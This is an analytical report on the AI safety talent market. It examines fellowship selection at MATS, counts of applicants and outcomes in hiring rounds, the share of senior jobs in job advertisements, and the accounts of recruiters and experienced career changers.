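A few applicants who missed the MATS score cutoff reached the mentors by other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 14 applicants whom the program advanced because they scored in the top tenth on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them. Their average score was 2.55, slightly above the average for all empirical applicants who reached the mentors, so they had probably come close to the cutoff.

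Mentors ranked eight people from another group of 14 who missed the cutoff. All eight had trained with one mentor who runs a separate selection process, so that mentor may have ranked them. Their success shows that someone who had worked with them rated them more highly than their MATS scores would suggest. AI safety employers often judge candidates this way too.

MATS added a larger group of 118 people because a language model had matched them to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 13 of them, or 11 percent, compared with 19 percent of all empirical applicants who reached this stage. A further 892 empirical applicants missed the cutoff and had no other route, and none of them got onto a list. If mentors would have ranked 11 percent of them too, the program missed about 98 acceptable applicants. The true number is unlikely to be zero, but it is probably lower than 98 because the 118 had higher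 scores on average and had been picked for their fit.

In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were about a quarter of all applicants but nearly half of those the mentors ranked. Most had presumably been rejected in an earlier round, so many people whom MATS once turned down later met its mentors' standard. Some had probably improved in the meantime, and people with little chance of success may not have reapplied. MATS didn't record which round returning applicants had applied to before or how far they had got, which makes it harder to tell whether they had improved or had been wrongly rejected earlier.

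Mentors also disagree about who is suitable. The Anthropic and OpenAI group turned down 80 people after its five-hour test, but other MATS mentors ranked 29 percent of them. A rejection may therefore reflect the needs of a particular project. Administrative mistakes can lead to rejections too. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, although two mentors had wanted to accept the application, and corrected the error only after the mentors contacted it.

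Following rejected applicants' careers would be the most direct way to find out whether they could do the work. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed the published results of 17 talent programs and found that none included a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Almost all of the programs should have the records to do one, since they score applications and keep contact details.

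Thomas-Walters proposed using regression discontinuity to compare applicants just above a program's cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the fellowship. If most applicants just below the cutoff were doing good AI safety research 18 months later, the program would have turned away employable people. Most cohorts are too small for a reliable comparison, so several programs would have to pool their data.

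In the discussion below the audit, Kidd opposed a different suggestion, that MATS choose randomly among its best applicants. He said that mentors volunteer their time and decide whom to accept, and that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows, so MATS would rather not risk losing mentors by assigning them people they hadn't chosen. Thomas-Walters replied that looking back at past applicants required no random choices and wouldn't affect any mentor. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but hadn't published the results.

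Without such follow-ups, how many people a program accepts gives some indication of how good it thought the applicants were. ERA planned about 20 places in 2023 but accepted 31 people, some of them remotely, because it had received so many excellent applications. That suggests a surplus of capable applicants, at least in ERA's judgment.

Żurek's review found that many fellowships leave places empty, including at least a few in governance that had received plenty of applications. Someone who works with ML4Good described how this happens in the discussion of the audit. A program might receive 100 applications, find that 15 people meet a fixed standard and run a course for those 15, although it could have taken 25. Its 15 percent acceptance rate would look like the result of too few places, when the program had actually run out of applicants it considered good enough.

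A program with empty places either has too few suitable applicants or fails to recognize some of them. The ML4Good commenter expected little difference between the last person accepted and the first one rejected, but thought most of a course's value came from its three best participants. On that view, filling the ten empty places would add little. If the same is true across the field, hundreds of applicants could do competent work under supervision while programs still competed for a few exceptional ones.

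## Application counts and outcomes for staff jobs

Records of hiring rounds for permanent jobs should be a better test of a talent shortage than fellowship acceptance rates, because a fellowship that runs out of good applicants can take fewer fellows, but an employer that hires nobody still has the work to do. AI safety organizations publish very few such records. Most of the available figures give either the number of applications or the outcome, but not both.

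### Research jobs

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), by a staff member at Apollo Research, reports that Apollo had far more good applicants than jobs, even though it was new. Apollo tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception. The staff member had held perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year and guessed that most technology companies working on AI safety got more than 100 applications per job.

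The author applied for such jobs in 2022, choosing five or six organizations and estimating a 5 to 20 percent chance of an offer from each, or roughly an even chance of at least one. The author reached the final stage several times but received no offers, and thought the people hired were clearly a better fit.

Apollo could choose people who were useful almost immediately, whereas employers in other industries expect to spend the first couple of months training a new hire. That suggests a surplus of trained researchers in 2023. But the account doesn't include the number of qualified applicants or compare beginners with people who could lead a team.

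In 2026, an alignment research team in London that works closely with the UK government's AI Security Institute paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals anonymously. It recruited seven researchers to start at the same time, and its research lead thought the hiring had gone very well. If all seven took the test, about one in seven of those tested got a job. The team then advertised for a senior generalist to help run it. Comparing the two searches would be informative once the second one ends.

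### Generalist jobs

The largest count for a single job is 670 applications, which one organization received for a special-projects role, a type of generalist post. The figure comes from the 2026 interviews with employers and experienced professionals changing careers. In the same interviews, another hiring manager reported routinely finding at least 20 people per round who seemed immediately qualified to advance, and a third leader was impressed by applicants' backgrounds in operations.

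The organizers of a 2026 residency for generalists gave a much gloomier account, based on their own experience and reports from organizations they know. They said research advertisements attract dozens of qualified applicants, while advertisements for other work may attract hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 people who meet the core requirements. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) likewise reports, based on anecdotes, that hundreds of people apply for many generalist jobs and almost none meet the employer's expectations. The organizers have an interest in saying that qualified generalists are scarce, because their residency trains them. Żurek may also have relied on some of the same anecdotes.

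One reason the accounts differ is that they count people at different stages. The manager who found 20 good candidates was deciding whom to advance, while the residency's organizers were counting people an employer might hire. Mieux Donner (2026), a French charity that raises money for other charities, published an unusually complete record of a hiring round, which shows how much the counts can differ between stages. The charity doesn't work on AI safety, but it recruits partly from the same communities and uses similar tests.

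| Stage | Entered | Passed | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 189 | 45% |
| Long practical task | 163 | 27 | 17% |
| Working session with staff | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| Final interview | 9 | 4 | 44% |

Mieux Donner found 4 of the 189 people who passed its first stage, or 2 percent, good enough to hire. At that rate, 20 promising applicants would yield fewer than one suitable person. The AI safety employer's rate was probably higher, because 20 people picked from hundreds should be stronger than the top 45 percent who passed Mieux Donner's first stage. Mieux Donner also limited the later stages to the number of people its staff could manage, so it may have turned away some who could have done the work. Still, a manager could easily see 20 excellent applications and finish the round with nobody to hire.

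Work tests can greatly change an employer's opinion of applicants. One AI safety organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in its work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well. At the charity Mieux Donner, scores on the written application had almost no correlation with performance on the practical tasks. Only people who had passed the first stage took the tasks, which would have weakened the correlation, but the charity still concluded that written applications are a poor guide to quality.

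Employers also differ in their standards. The residency's core requirements were general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. In a hypothetical pool of 500 applicants, 30 percent are competent, 20 percent are committed and 15 percent know the field. If these qualities are unrelated, 4 or 5 applicants have all three, while 30 have the first two and would suit an employer willing to teach them about AI safety. Real applicants who care about the mission are more likely to know the field, so the difference would be smaller, but a single requirement could still determine whether an employer reports a shortage.

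Some jobs don't need all three qualities. The residency's organizers consider knowledge of AI safety essential for managing programs or talent, but not for finance, law or human resources. Two jobs on the same operations team could therefore attract the same number of applications but very different numbers of suitable applicants.

Employers filling a senior job may also want someone with a long career. When ENAIS, a European AI safety network, was looking for a director, it told unsuccessful applicants that some had very impressive records but no experience in building the AI safety field, while others had that experience but less than about three years of other work. Żurek describes the same choice in hiring for senior operations jobs, where the available candidates are mostly junior people committed to the mission and senior people who aren't. ENAIS had several qualified applicants or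 hardly any, depending on which kind of experience one thinks a new director could gain on the job.

### Grantmaking rounds with few hires

In late 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was recruiting for more than 20 jobs on global catastrophic risks. In its *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session, staff reported about 50 applicants to the technical AI safety team, which had listed four kinds of jobs, and 100 to the AI governance team, which had listed three. That is about 13 and 33 applicants per listing. More than two weeks remained before the deadline, and staff expected many people to apply near the end.

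Eli Rose, who worked on the team that brings people into the field, disagreed with a reader who assumed that the best applicants would be so similar that it would hardly matter which of them took the job. In the team's earlier rounds, it had often seemed that nobody would have been hired without the top one to three candidates. Rose had also seen rounds end with no hires. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed that without the top few applicants, the organization would probably have hired nobody or significantly fewer people.

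Rose's tentative guess was that the organization's standard had been somewhat too high. Its teams were unsure of their strategy, so they looked for people with a wide range of skills who could adapt if priorities changed. If that explanation is right, the employer's uncertainty caused part of the apparent scarcity. The jobs in the 2023 round were below Program Officer grade. If the earlier rounds were for similar grades, the organization had trouble finding acceptable people for jobs well below the top of the career ladder.

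Besides its public rounds, Open Philanthropy had hired three people for its governance team in non-public rounds and one for its technical team through private recruiting. One of its recruiters nevertheless thought, without specific data, that only a minority of hires across the organization came through referrals or networking. Many of the best hires had no previous connection to the organization.

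Coefficient Giving, which routinely hires fewer people than it plans to, sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists in its 2026 hiring round. Muehlhauser explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that when a strong candidate declines an offer, the organization often ends up with one fewer grantmaker instead of a slightly weaker one. That fits the 2023 accounts but contrasts with Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, in which employers on average expected their second choice to provide most of the value of their first.

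It is unclear from these statements how large the shortfall was. "Fewer hires than planned" could mean nine people instead of ten, or two. Funders have also grown quickly despite their hiring problems, though a shortage may have slowed their growth. According to Żurek, Longview Philanthropy went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period.

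### Why raw counts mislead

Applying takes much less effort than proving that one can do the work. A former employee of METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, once promised an interview to anyone who scored well on one of the tests METR gives to those models, regardless of work history, and offered to pay for the trip. Many people had expressed interest in working at METR, but nobody sent in a result.

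Websites that fill in forms automatically make high application counts even less informative. One online commenter claimed, without data, that more than 800 of the over 1,200 applications for a job at Open Philanthropy must have been nonsense or very low effort. Fellowships have the same problem. Applications to Kairos's SPAR fellowship rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, but the number of good ones grew more slowly.

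Of Mieux Donner's 424 applications, 66 (about one in six) showed signs of unedited AI writing, though only 7 were direct copies with nothing added. Eighteen of the 66 (27 percent) passed the first stage, compared with 48 percent of the others, so discarding all 66 would have lost some people the charity considered promising. The charity had tested its questions on leading AI models beforehand and set its scale so that a typical chatbot answer would score about 5 out of 10, which probably kept many generic answers from passing.

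AI can also inflate the number of applicants who look qualified. Employers in the 2026 interviews described résumés that matched the job advertisement too closely to be authentic. One recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés. If an employer counts these people as qualified and later rejects them, an outsider may conclude that the employer is turning away good candidates.

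Hurried reading also causes employers to reject suitable applicants. Employers spent from about 30 seconds to five minutes on each applicant. At those rates, reading 670 applications would take between just under 6 hours and 56 hours. A manager with only 6 hours is likely to scan for familiar employers and fellowships, and could easily miss a suitable outsider.

Job titles also affect the number of applications. Mieux Donner received 161 applications for a communications and partnerships job but 33 for a "growth hacker" job, which involves attracting new users or donors. Similar shares of applicants passed the first stage, 42 and 39 percent respectively. The charity thinks familiar titles attract more people because job hunters search by function, although the growth job also required rarer skills. It found that vague titles such as "generalist" attract fewer people, so the 670 applications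 for a special-projects job are surprising.

Where an employer advertises can matter more than how many people see the advertisement. Mieux Donner got 76 applicants and no finalists from LinkedIn, but 60 applicants and two of its four finalists from a specialized French job board. Another organization could double its application count by advertising more widely and still not find anyone else it would hire.

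Failed hiring rounds can make scarce candidates seem plentiful. If 150 people apply for a director's job, nobody is hired, and another 150 apply in a second round, the employer can report 300 applications for one job. An animal advocacy careers organization found that employers reposted 18 percent of the about 380 jobs it classed as high-impact between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5 percent of its other listings. It classed some jobs as high-impact because they required scarce skills, so part of the difference follows from the definition. Repost rates for AI safety jobs, calculated separately for junior and senior roles, would be more informative than application counts.

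### A junior and a senior round compared

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI safety nonprofit advertises for a junior research engineer and a director of operations, and keeps full records of both hiring rounds. A person is "qualified" if they could do the job with the supervision available.

| Invented figures | Junior research engineer | Director of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 120 |
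| Qualified applicants | 40 | 4 |
| Finalists | 8 | 4 |
| Finalists who would accept an offer | 6 | 1 |
| Hires | 1 | 1 |

The junior job is five times as competitive by applications alone, but both jobs attract plenty of people and get filled. A more useful measure is the number of available candidates, meaning qualified people who would accept the job. The employer estimates this by multiplying the number of qualified applicants by the share of finalists who would accept, which gives 40 × 6/8 = 30 for the junior job and 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the senior one.

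If the chosen engineer takes another job, about 29 people could replace them. If the chosen director takes another job, the hiring round fails, even though 119 other people applied. The calculation assumes that the junior finalists are typical of all 40 qualified applicants. The best candidates may have more offers than the others. If so, the others would be more likely to accept, and the true number of qualified applicants who would take the job would be above 30.

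An employer's options depend on why candidates decline. If the other three finalists for the director's job wanted a higher salary, the nonprofit could have had four available candidates by offering more. That might not have helped if they had declined because they preferred research.

Multiplying one employer's figures by the number of employers can overstate the field's supply of candidates, because the same people may apply to several jobs. Suppose ten nonprofits each have one of these junior jobs and one of these senior jobs, and the same people apply to all ten. Each nonprofit would count 30 available engineers and one available director. A survey that added up their answers would report 300 engineers and 10 directors, but there would be only 30 engineers and one director in total. Twenty engineers would miss out on a job, and nine of the ten director jobs would stay empty.

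### Published outcomes by seniority

The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, is a good example of what organizations publish. It reports that GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025 and that its full-time staff, including visiting researchers, grew from around 30 to 40. It names many of the new staff but doesn't give the number of applicants for each job.

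GovAI filled some senior jobs. A new director of operations joined in June 2025, and a general counsel was among its latest hires. It also promoted its head of talent development to director and another employee to research manager, and offered three former visiting researchers more permanent jobs. Promotions like these can meet a need for experienced staff without a public hiring round. Yet GovAI describes the field's demand for people outside research as urgent, and in 2026 it created a fellowship track for professionals from areas such as operations and communications. GovAI's success in hiring may have depended on its reputation, or on a supply of visiting researchers that smaller organizations don't have.

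In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that it needed to compete for specialists who expected to start a new job within about a week of applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it let the institute hire a small number of people without the usual open competition, provided that they passed several technical and behavioral interviews. The commission later raised the limit on the number of these hires. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said the process had let it compete successfully for highly technical people.

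Of the exceptions it approves, the regulator publishes only those for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above. This list can show that the government wanted to make an appointment quickly, but not how many suitable people it considered or how many searches failed. The AI Security Institute also invites expressions of interest, for example in its team on cyber and autonomous systems. According to its *Expression of Interest* notice, AI tools may help staff summarize and prioritize applications, but people make every decision. People who submit these forms may not be competing for a particular vacancy, so counting them with ordinary applicants would give a misleading number of applicants per job.

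The Centre for Effective Altruism had recruitment records for 34 jobs in April 2022 but analyzed only 12 of them. It excluded ten jobs because recruitment was still in progress, and eight because teams had tracked the process separately. Some of the ten had probably just opened, but others may have remained open because nobody suitable had applied. A dataset limited to completed searches would make jobs look easier to fill than they are, especially those that take longest to fill.

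No public dataset gives the number of applicants, finalists and offers, and the outcomes, for a set of junior and senior hiring rounds in AI safety. Without those records, nobody can calculate whether senior searches fail more often than junior ones, or whether the number of qualified people per job has changed since Apollo's account in 2023. The published figure of 670 applications doesn't specify the job's level or how many applicants were beginners, so it isn't evidence of a junior surplus. Coefficient Giving hasn't published whether the positions it left unfilled were junior or senior.

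## Seniority in job advertisements

Employers rarely publish the results of their hiring rounds, but their job advertisements are public and usually give some idea of a job's level. The two main counts of senior jobs in AI safety advertisements differ widely. AIS Hiring Snapshot found senior titles on 46 percent of the jobs open at eight organizations on June 17, 2026. Żurek found leadership titles on about 10 percent of the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026.

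### The snapshot of June 2026

Of the 69 jobs in the snapshot, 32 had a senior title and 4 (6 percent) counted as open to early-career applicants. The author calls this an "entry-level cliff".

A simple program classified the jobs using the rules in AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026). A title counts as entry-level if it contains a word such as "intern", "fellow", "junior" or "graduate", and as senior if it contains a word such as "senior", "staff", "principal", "lead", "head", "director", "chief", "manager" or "founding". Titles with none of these words, such as "Research Engineer", stay unclassified. A job counts as open to early-career applicants if its title is entry-level or its stated minimum experience is two years or less.

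Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median among those was four. The author considers four years a high bar, though it falls within the range 80,000 Hours calls junior.

Nearly half of the jobs had neither a senior title nor any sign of being open to early-career applicants. The 6 percent figure counts them all as closed, but some employers advertising for a "Research Engineer" would take a recent graduate with a good project. If all of these jobs were open, the share would be 54 percent. Many surely require experience, but the titles don't show how many.

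The senior category has problems too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs courses, had 15 of the 69 jobs. A separate 2026 list of its openings, 80,000 Hours' *Center for AI Safety*, gives the experience that 80,000 Hours thinks each job calls for:

| Job title | Level under the snapshot's title rule | Experience according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, Programs | Senior | 1 to 9 years |
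| Senior Manager, Programs | Senior | 5 to 9 years |
| Senior Manager, Strategy and Operations | Senior | 1 to 9 years |
| Senior Manager, Product Marketing | Senior | 5 to 9 years |
| Social Media and Community Manager | Senior | 5 to 9 years |
| Research Engineer / Research Scientist | Unclassified | 5 to 9 years |
| Research Engineer Intern | Entry-level | Entry-level |

Five of the seven titles count as senior, yet none of the jobs is in 80,000 Hours' senior category, which starts at 10 years of experience. The rule counts a social media manager as senior but not a research scientist, although 80,000 Hours expects the same experience from both. The word "staff" could cause similar mistakes. Many AI companies call engineers of every grade "members of technical staff", and the program would count them all as senior unless it had an exception for that title.

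The snapshot describes its title rules as coarse and publishes them so that others can disagree. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* used a more careful method to pick out AI development jobs from a sample of 56,000 American advertisements. Experts labeled some of the advertisements, and the researchers used these to train and check a model that classified the rest from their text. The same approach would work for seniority if experts recorded whether each job involved directing other people's work, although the snapshot has only 69 advertisements, few enough for one person to read them all.

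The choice of employers also affects the result. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 24 of the jobs under Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire and the Center for AI Safety together account for 57 percent of the total. Apollo Research had 12 jobs, the UK's AI Security Institute had 6, and Epoch AI, METR, BlueDot Impact and Eleos AI had 2 to 5 each. The program reads only certain standard formats, so it missed Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research, whose jobs the author plans to add by hand. The roster doesn't mention MATS, Coefficient Giving or any other funder.

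The author also found a nearly identical share of early-career jobs in Anthropic's listings and takes this as a sign that the cliff extends across the whole field. But most of Anthropic's jobs aren't safety work, so the similarity suggests that AI employers in general advertise few jobs for beginners. *We Analyzed 35,000 AI Startup Job Listings. Only 1.3% Are Entry-Level* (2026), from the job board Fast AI Startup Jobs, found only 458 internships and new-graduate jobs among 35,450 listings. Its definition of entry-level is narrower than the snapshot's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but AI safety doesn't look unusually closed to beginners.

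### Leadership jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board

Żurek's study covers far more employers over a much longer period. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, supplied 3,654 advertisements from 540 organizations. Żurek counted a job as leadership if its title contained a word such as "Chief", "President", "Head", "Director", "Founder" or "Board", excluding assistants to people with those titles. By this count, 142 organizations advertised 349 leadership jobs on the board in three years, and the other 398 advertised none.

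80,000 Hours tags each job with one or more of the main skills it requires. Leadership jobs had a very different mix of tags from the whole set:

| Skill tag | Leadership jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 52% | 14% |
| Operations | 36% | 19% |
| Policy | 34% | 24% |
| Strategy | 27% | 12% (since June 2024) |
| Research | 9% | 43% |

Żurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to fill leadership jobs. The tags only weakly support this because they cover only the most important skills, so an ad for a director who needs to understand research may have no research tag, as Żurek acknowledged. 80,000 Hours also counted strategy as operations until mid-2024, when it gave strategy its own tag, so the operations share is too high and the strategy share is too low.

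The title rule is a bigger problem for Żurek's conclusion, because it leaves out titles such as "Research Lead", "Research Manager" and "Principal Scientist". In the whole dataset, 148 jobs had both research and management tags. Only about 30 leadership jobs had a research tag, so at least 118 of those 148 fell outside the leadership category. They probably include many of the jobs for research supervisors, the group MATS found to be scarce. The low research share among leadership jobs may therefore mean only that research leaders seldom have "Director" or "Head" in their titles.

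Counting every job with a management tag as leadership, whatever its title, would add 329 jobs and raise the leadership share from 10 to 19 percent. Some of those jobs are fairly junior, like the program manager job at the Center for AI Safety.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that most of the AI jobs posted on the organization's board in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience. These two groups also grew the most as the total rose from an average of 63 jobs a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024. There were fewer jobs for complete beginners or for people with at least ten years of experience.

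### Why one share is 46 percent and the other 10

The title rules alone can produce a difference this large. Żurek's rule would count none of the seven jobs at the Center for AI Safety as leadership, while the snapshot's rule counts five as senior. Only the snapshot's rule includes "manager", "lead", "staff" and "senior", which are common in job titles.

The employers differ too. Żurek's data include 645 jobs at six large technology and AI companies, 386 in government and 229 at universities, but only 440 at the 53 nongovernmental organizations Żurek identified. A company that hires 50 engineers may need only one new director, so large employers lower the share of leadership jobs. 80,000 Hours also selects which jobs to list. It spends less than a minute on most jobs from employers it knows, and includes some mainly because they would help people build skills for later.

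The third reason is that Żurek counted advertisements over three years, while the snapshot covers a single day, and jobs that take longer to fill are more likely to be open on any given day. Suppose an employer advertises ten junior jobs a year that each take one month to fill, and ten senior jobs that each take four. On an average day, 0.83 junior jobs (10 × 1/12) and 3.33 senior jobs (10 × 4/12) would be open. A snapshot would therefore be 80 percent senior on average, even though the employer advertises equal numbers of both.

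In general, if *n* is the number of jobs posted in a year and *t* is the average time they stay open, the expected senior share of a snapshot is

*n*ₛ*t*ₛ / (*n*ₛ*t*ₛ + *n*ⱼ*t*ⱼ),

where *s* stands for senior and *j* for junior.

Slow hiring probably can't explain the whole difference between 46 and 10 percent. By the same formula, if both counts had used the same employers and title rule, senior jobs would have to stay open about eight times as long as the others to produce that difference. If the others took six weeks to fill, senior jobs would take almost a year. Advertisements do vary a lot in how long they stay up. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for technical AI work, found that a quarter closed within 19 days and a quarter stayed up for more than 110. But an eightfold average difference between senior and other jobs would be surprising. The title rules and the mix of employers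 probably account for much of the gap.

Some notices never close because they don't advertise an actual vacancy. In *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, Epoch AI invites people to express interest in future work and says staff don't regularly review submissions. A notice like this would appear in every snapshot but only once in a count of new advertisements. Epoch AI is one of the eight employers in the snapshot, and the published rules don't mention removing such notices. Żurek also left them in but thought there were very few.

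Żurek's total can also be wrong if an employer readvertises a job it failed to fill, which counts one position twice, or hires five junior engineers through one advertisement, which counts five positions as one. Żurek thought neither would affect the results much. If failed searches are more common for directors and group hiring is more common for juniors, both would make the leadership share too high.

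### Unadvertised jobs and fellowships

AIS Hiring Snapshot concludes that its figures, if anything, understate how hard it is to enter the field early in a career, because much senior hiring is never advertised. This premise is plausible, since 80,000 Hours often hears from employers that would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience but may not advertise for them.

In an online comment, Barnes guessed that over 80 percent of senior hires and roughly 20 percent of junior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public posting. This is an impression of a movement wider than AI safety. A recruiter at Open Philanthropy had a different impression, that only a minority of hires there came through referrals or networking.

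Barnes guesses that employers advertise about one in five senior jobs and four in five junior jobs. At those rates, the 32 senior jobs in the snapshot would imply 160 in total, and the 4 early-career jobs would imply 5. If the number of other jobs stays at about 33, the early-career share falls from 6 percent to about 2.5 percent. This assumes that unadvertised jobs stay open as long as advertised ones. So the author is right that unadvertised senior jobs make the early-career share look too high.

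However, the number of early-career jobs has risen from 4 to 5. How hard it is to enter the field depends on the number of junior openings and the number of beginners competing for them, and recruiting a director without advertising changes neither. It may even help a beginner if the director has time to supervise someone. The extra junior job is probably out of reach for a person with no contacts, but it makes entry easier for someone whose mentor recommends them.

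Barnes was agreeing with another person's guess that as many as 30 to 50 percent of paid jobs in the movement might not go through ordinary open hiring rounds. If every job is either senior or junior, both guesses can be right only if 17 to 50 percent of all hires are senior. Senior jobs would then make up 5 to 20 percent of advertised jobs. The 10 percent share of leadership titles on the job board falls within that range, so a third of all hires in the field could still be senior.

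The snapshot misses many junior openings because it leaves out most fellowships, the usual way into research jobs. MATS made 126 offers in one round in summer 2026, nearly twice the number of jobs in the whole snapshot. The snapshot's rules treat "fellow" as an entry-level word, but its eight employers don't include the programs that take most of the fellows. GovAI has yet to be added, and both of the openings 80,000 Hours listed for it were summer fellowships for 2027. Even if the snapshot included every fellowship, each would probably count as one advertisement, however many places it offered.

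Fellowships can also lead to junior hiring that is never advertised on a job board, because a mentor can offer a job directly to a fellow whose work they like. Headhunters may add to this unadvertised hiring. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours was recruiting someone to find candidates for its headhunting service, partly by building partnerships with fellowships.

But fellowships are temporary, and most select for research skills, which leaves few places for people who want to work in operations or run programs. The snapshot therefore probably overstates how hard entry is for researchers, but it may be fairly accurate for generalists.

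### What advertisements show about demand

An advertisement is fairly good evidence that an employer wants to hire, because the employer has to describe the job and deal with applicants. The growth from 63 to 105 jobs a month on the 80,000 Hours board therefore suggests that demand rose between 2023 and 2024, although 80,000 Hours also got better at finding jobs to list over the years. Advertisements can also reveal what employers are planning. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used them to look for clues about future products and the bottlenecks companies expect. The frequent management and operations tags on leadership jobs in AI safety are consistent with employers telling Barnes that they had trouble finding chiefs of staff.

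A shortage depends on supply as well as demand, and job advertisements contain almost no information about supply. Suppose ten nonprofits each advertise for a director of operations for four months. Each might have six good candidates after two weeks and spend the rest of the time on interviews, work tests and references, or each might get no suitable applicants until the last week. The advertisements would be identical in both cases, and so would any snapshot of them taken during that period.

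The number of senior advertisements can even fall as a shortage gets worse. After two failed hiring rounds, an employer may stop advertising and ask a headhunter for help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives another example, in which an organization can't replace its leader and a researcher takes over out of a sense of duty.

Job advertisements can't establish a surplus of junior candidates either, because they don't show how many people are looking for work. Four early-career openings at eight organizations would be plenty for a few beginners but far too few for hundreds.

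## Reports from recruiters and experienced candidates

A senior job can stay open because no experienced people apply or because employers reject those who do. Candidates and recruiters know more about who applies than job advertisements can show. In accounts from 2026, they agree that many experienced people are trying to enter AI safety but disagree about how many could do the jobs.

### Candidates' experiences of hiring

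In 2026, the team that had interviewed employers about generalist jobs held 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals making a serious effort to enter the field and seven with organization leaders and people who match candidates with jobs. Most of the 18 came forward because of the team's first article, which described how hard it is for outsiders to get in. The interviewers were changing careers themselves. They didn't separate candidates who had succeeded from those still looking, so their findings don't include a success rate.

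The candidates had worked for an average of 15 years, and some for more than 30, in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to move into AI safety. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring programs. Two candidates with more than 25 years' experience each knew groups of colleagues considering the same move.

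One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the organization's leaders and a work trial. The whole process was more than the candidate would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with the work they had submitted.

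Seven candidates considered the field's hiring conservative, and some accounts described employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. Candidates contrasted this with the large risks the field takes in grantmaking. An employer's caution can still make sense, depending on how long the job would stay empty. Suppose a team would lose 12 months of work to a bad hire, and three more months of searching would turn up someone reliable. If *p* is the chance that the current candidate turns out badly, the team loses an average of 12*p* months by hiring now and 3 months by waiting, so waiting is better only if *p* is above 25 percent. If the search would take six months instead of three, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

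Slow hiring and missing feedback are also common outside AI safety. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) describes longer hiring processes and very large numbers of applicants across the American job market. Complaints about how employers judge experience are more informative, because they directly concern whether suitable people get through the hiring process.

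Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning to assess the kind of work they were hiring for, and nine candidates didn't know what evidence employers wanted. One employer used a work test that tested a different skill from the one in the job description. Five people on the hiring side also described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and which terms they used. Three organizations admitted having trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. These admissions are stronger evidence than the candidates' complaints, since employers have little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

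Stereotypes may also play a part. Several people told a public health worker with a 20-year career, mostly in government, that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. The worker replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions under great uncertainty.

Seven of the 18 felt they could no longer keep investing in the change. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it. Three candidates had won transition grants or paid fellowships. So some of the experienced people who respond to the field's appeals leave again or work outside the organizations that had asked for them.

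### Whether good senior candidates go to waste

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the Generator Residency, a three-month program for generalists in Berkeley. One participant, a recruiter, set out in the summer of 2026 to find senior operations staff for AI safety organizations. By a rough count in mid-July, only 7 of 27 searches for such staff over the previous six months had led to a hire, although many had attracted hundreds of applicants. About half of the successful searches were closed rounds, in which employers consider only people they approach or hear about through referrals. Employers filled some of the other 20 jobs in the following month.

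The recruiter at first concluded from these numbers that operations professionals with enough experience, context and commitment to AI safety were very rare. The recruiter then spoke to about 100 people, roughly 40 percent of whom had worked for more than ten years. Dozens of them seemed to have all three, and the recruiter largely abandoned the earlier view. Most of the career changers had discovered AI safety within the past six months and were already applying for jobs, whereas some people who plan talent programs assume that a senior professional needs 12 to 18 months to move into the field.

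Many of these people had been rejected at the first stage, sometimes for jobs advertised as junior, and never learned why. Others had reached the final stage and were told they weren't a good cultural fit. The recruiter also complained that strong runners-up usually have to start their job search over. An employer may spend weeks testing two finalists, hire one and never mention the other to anyone else, even when another organization is looking for someone similar.

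The claim that these people are being wasted depends heavily on the recruiter's judgment. The recruiter had talked to the candidates but hadn't seen most of them work, and people with impressive operations résumés have done badly in at least one AI safety organization's work trials. About half of the 100 were fellow residents or people the recruiter had met at a conference, so they were probably more committed than most. The recruiter had made about 60 referrals, the earliest only two weeks before, and few had led to offers, though several hiring managers said the referrals were useful.

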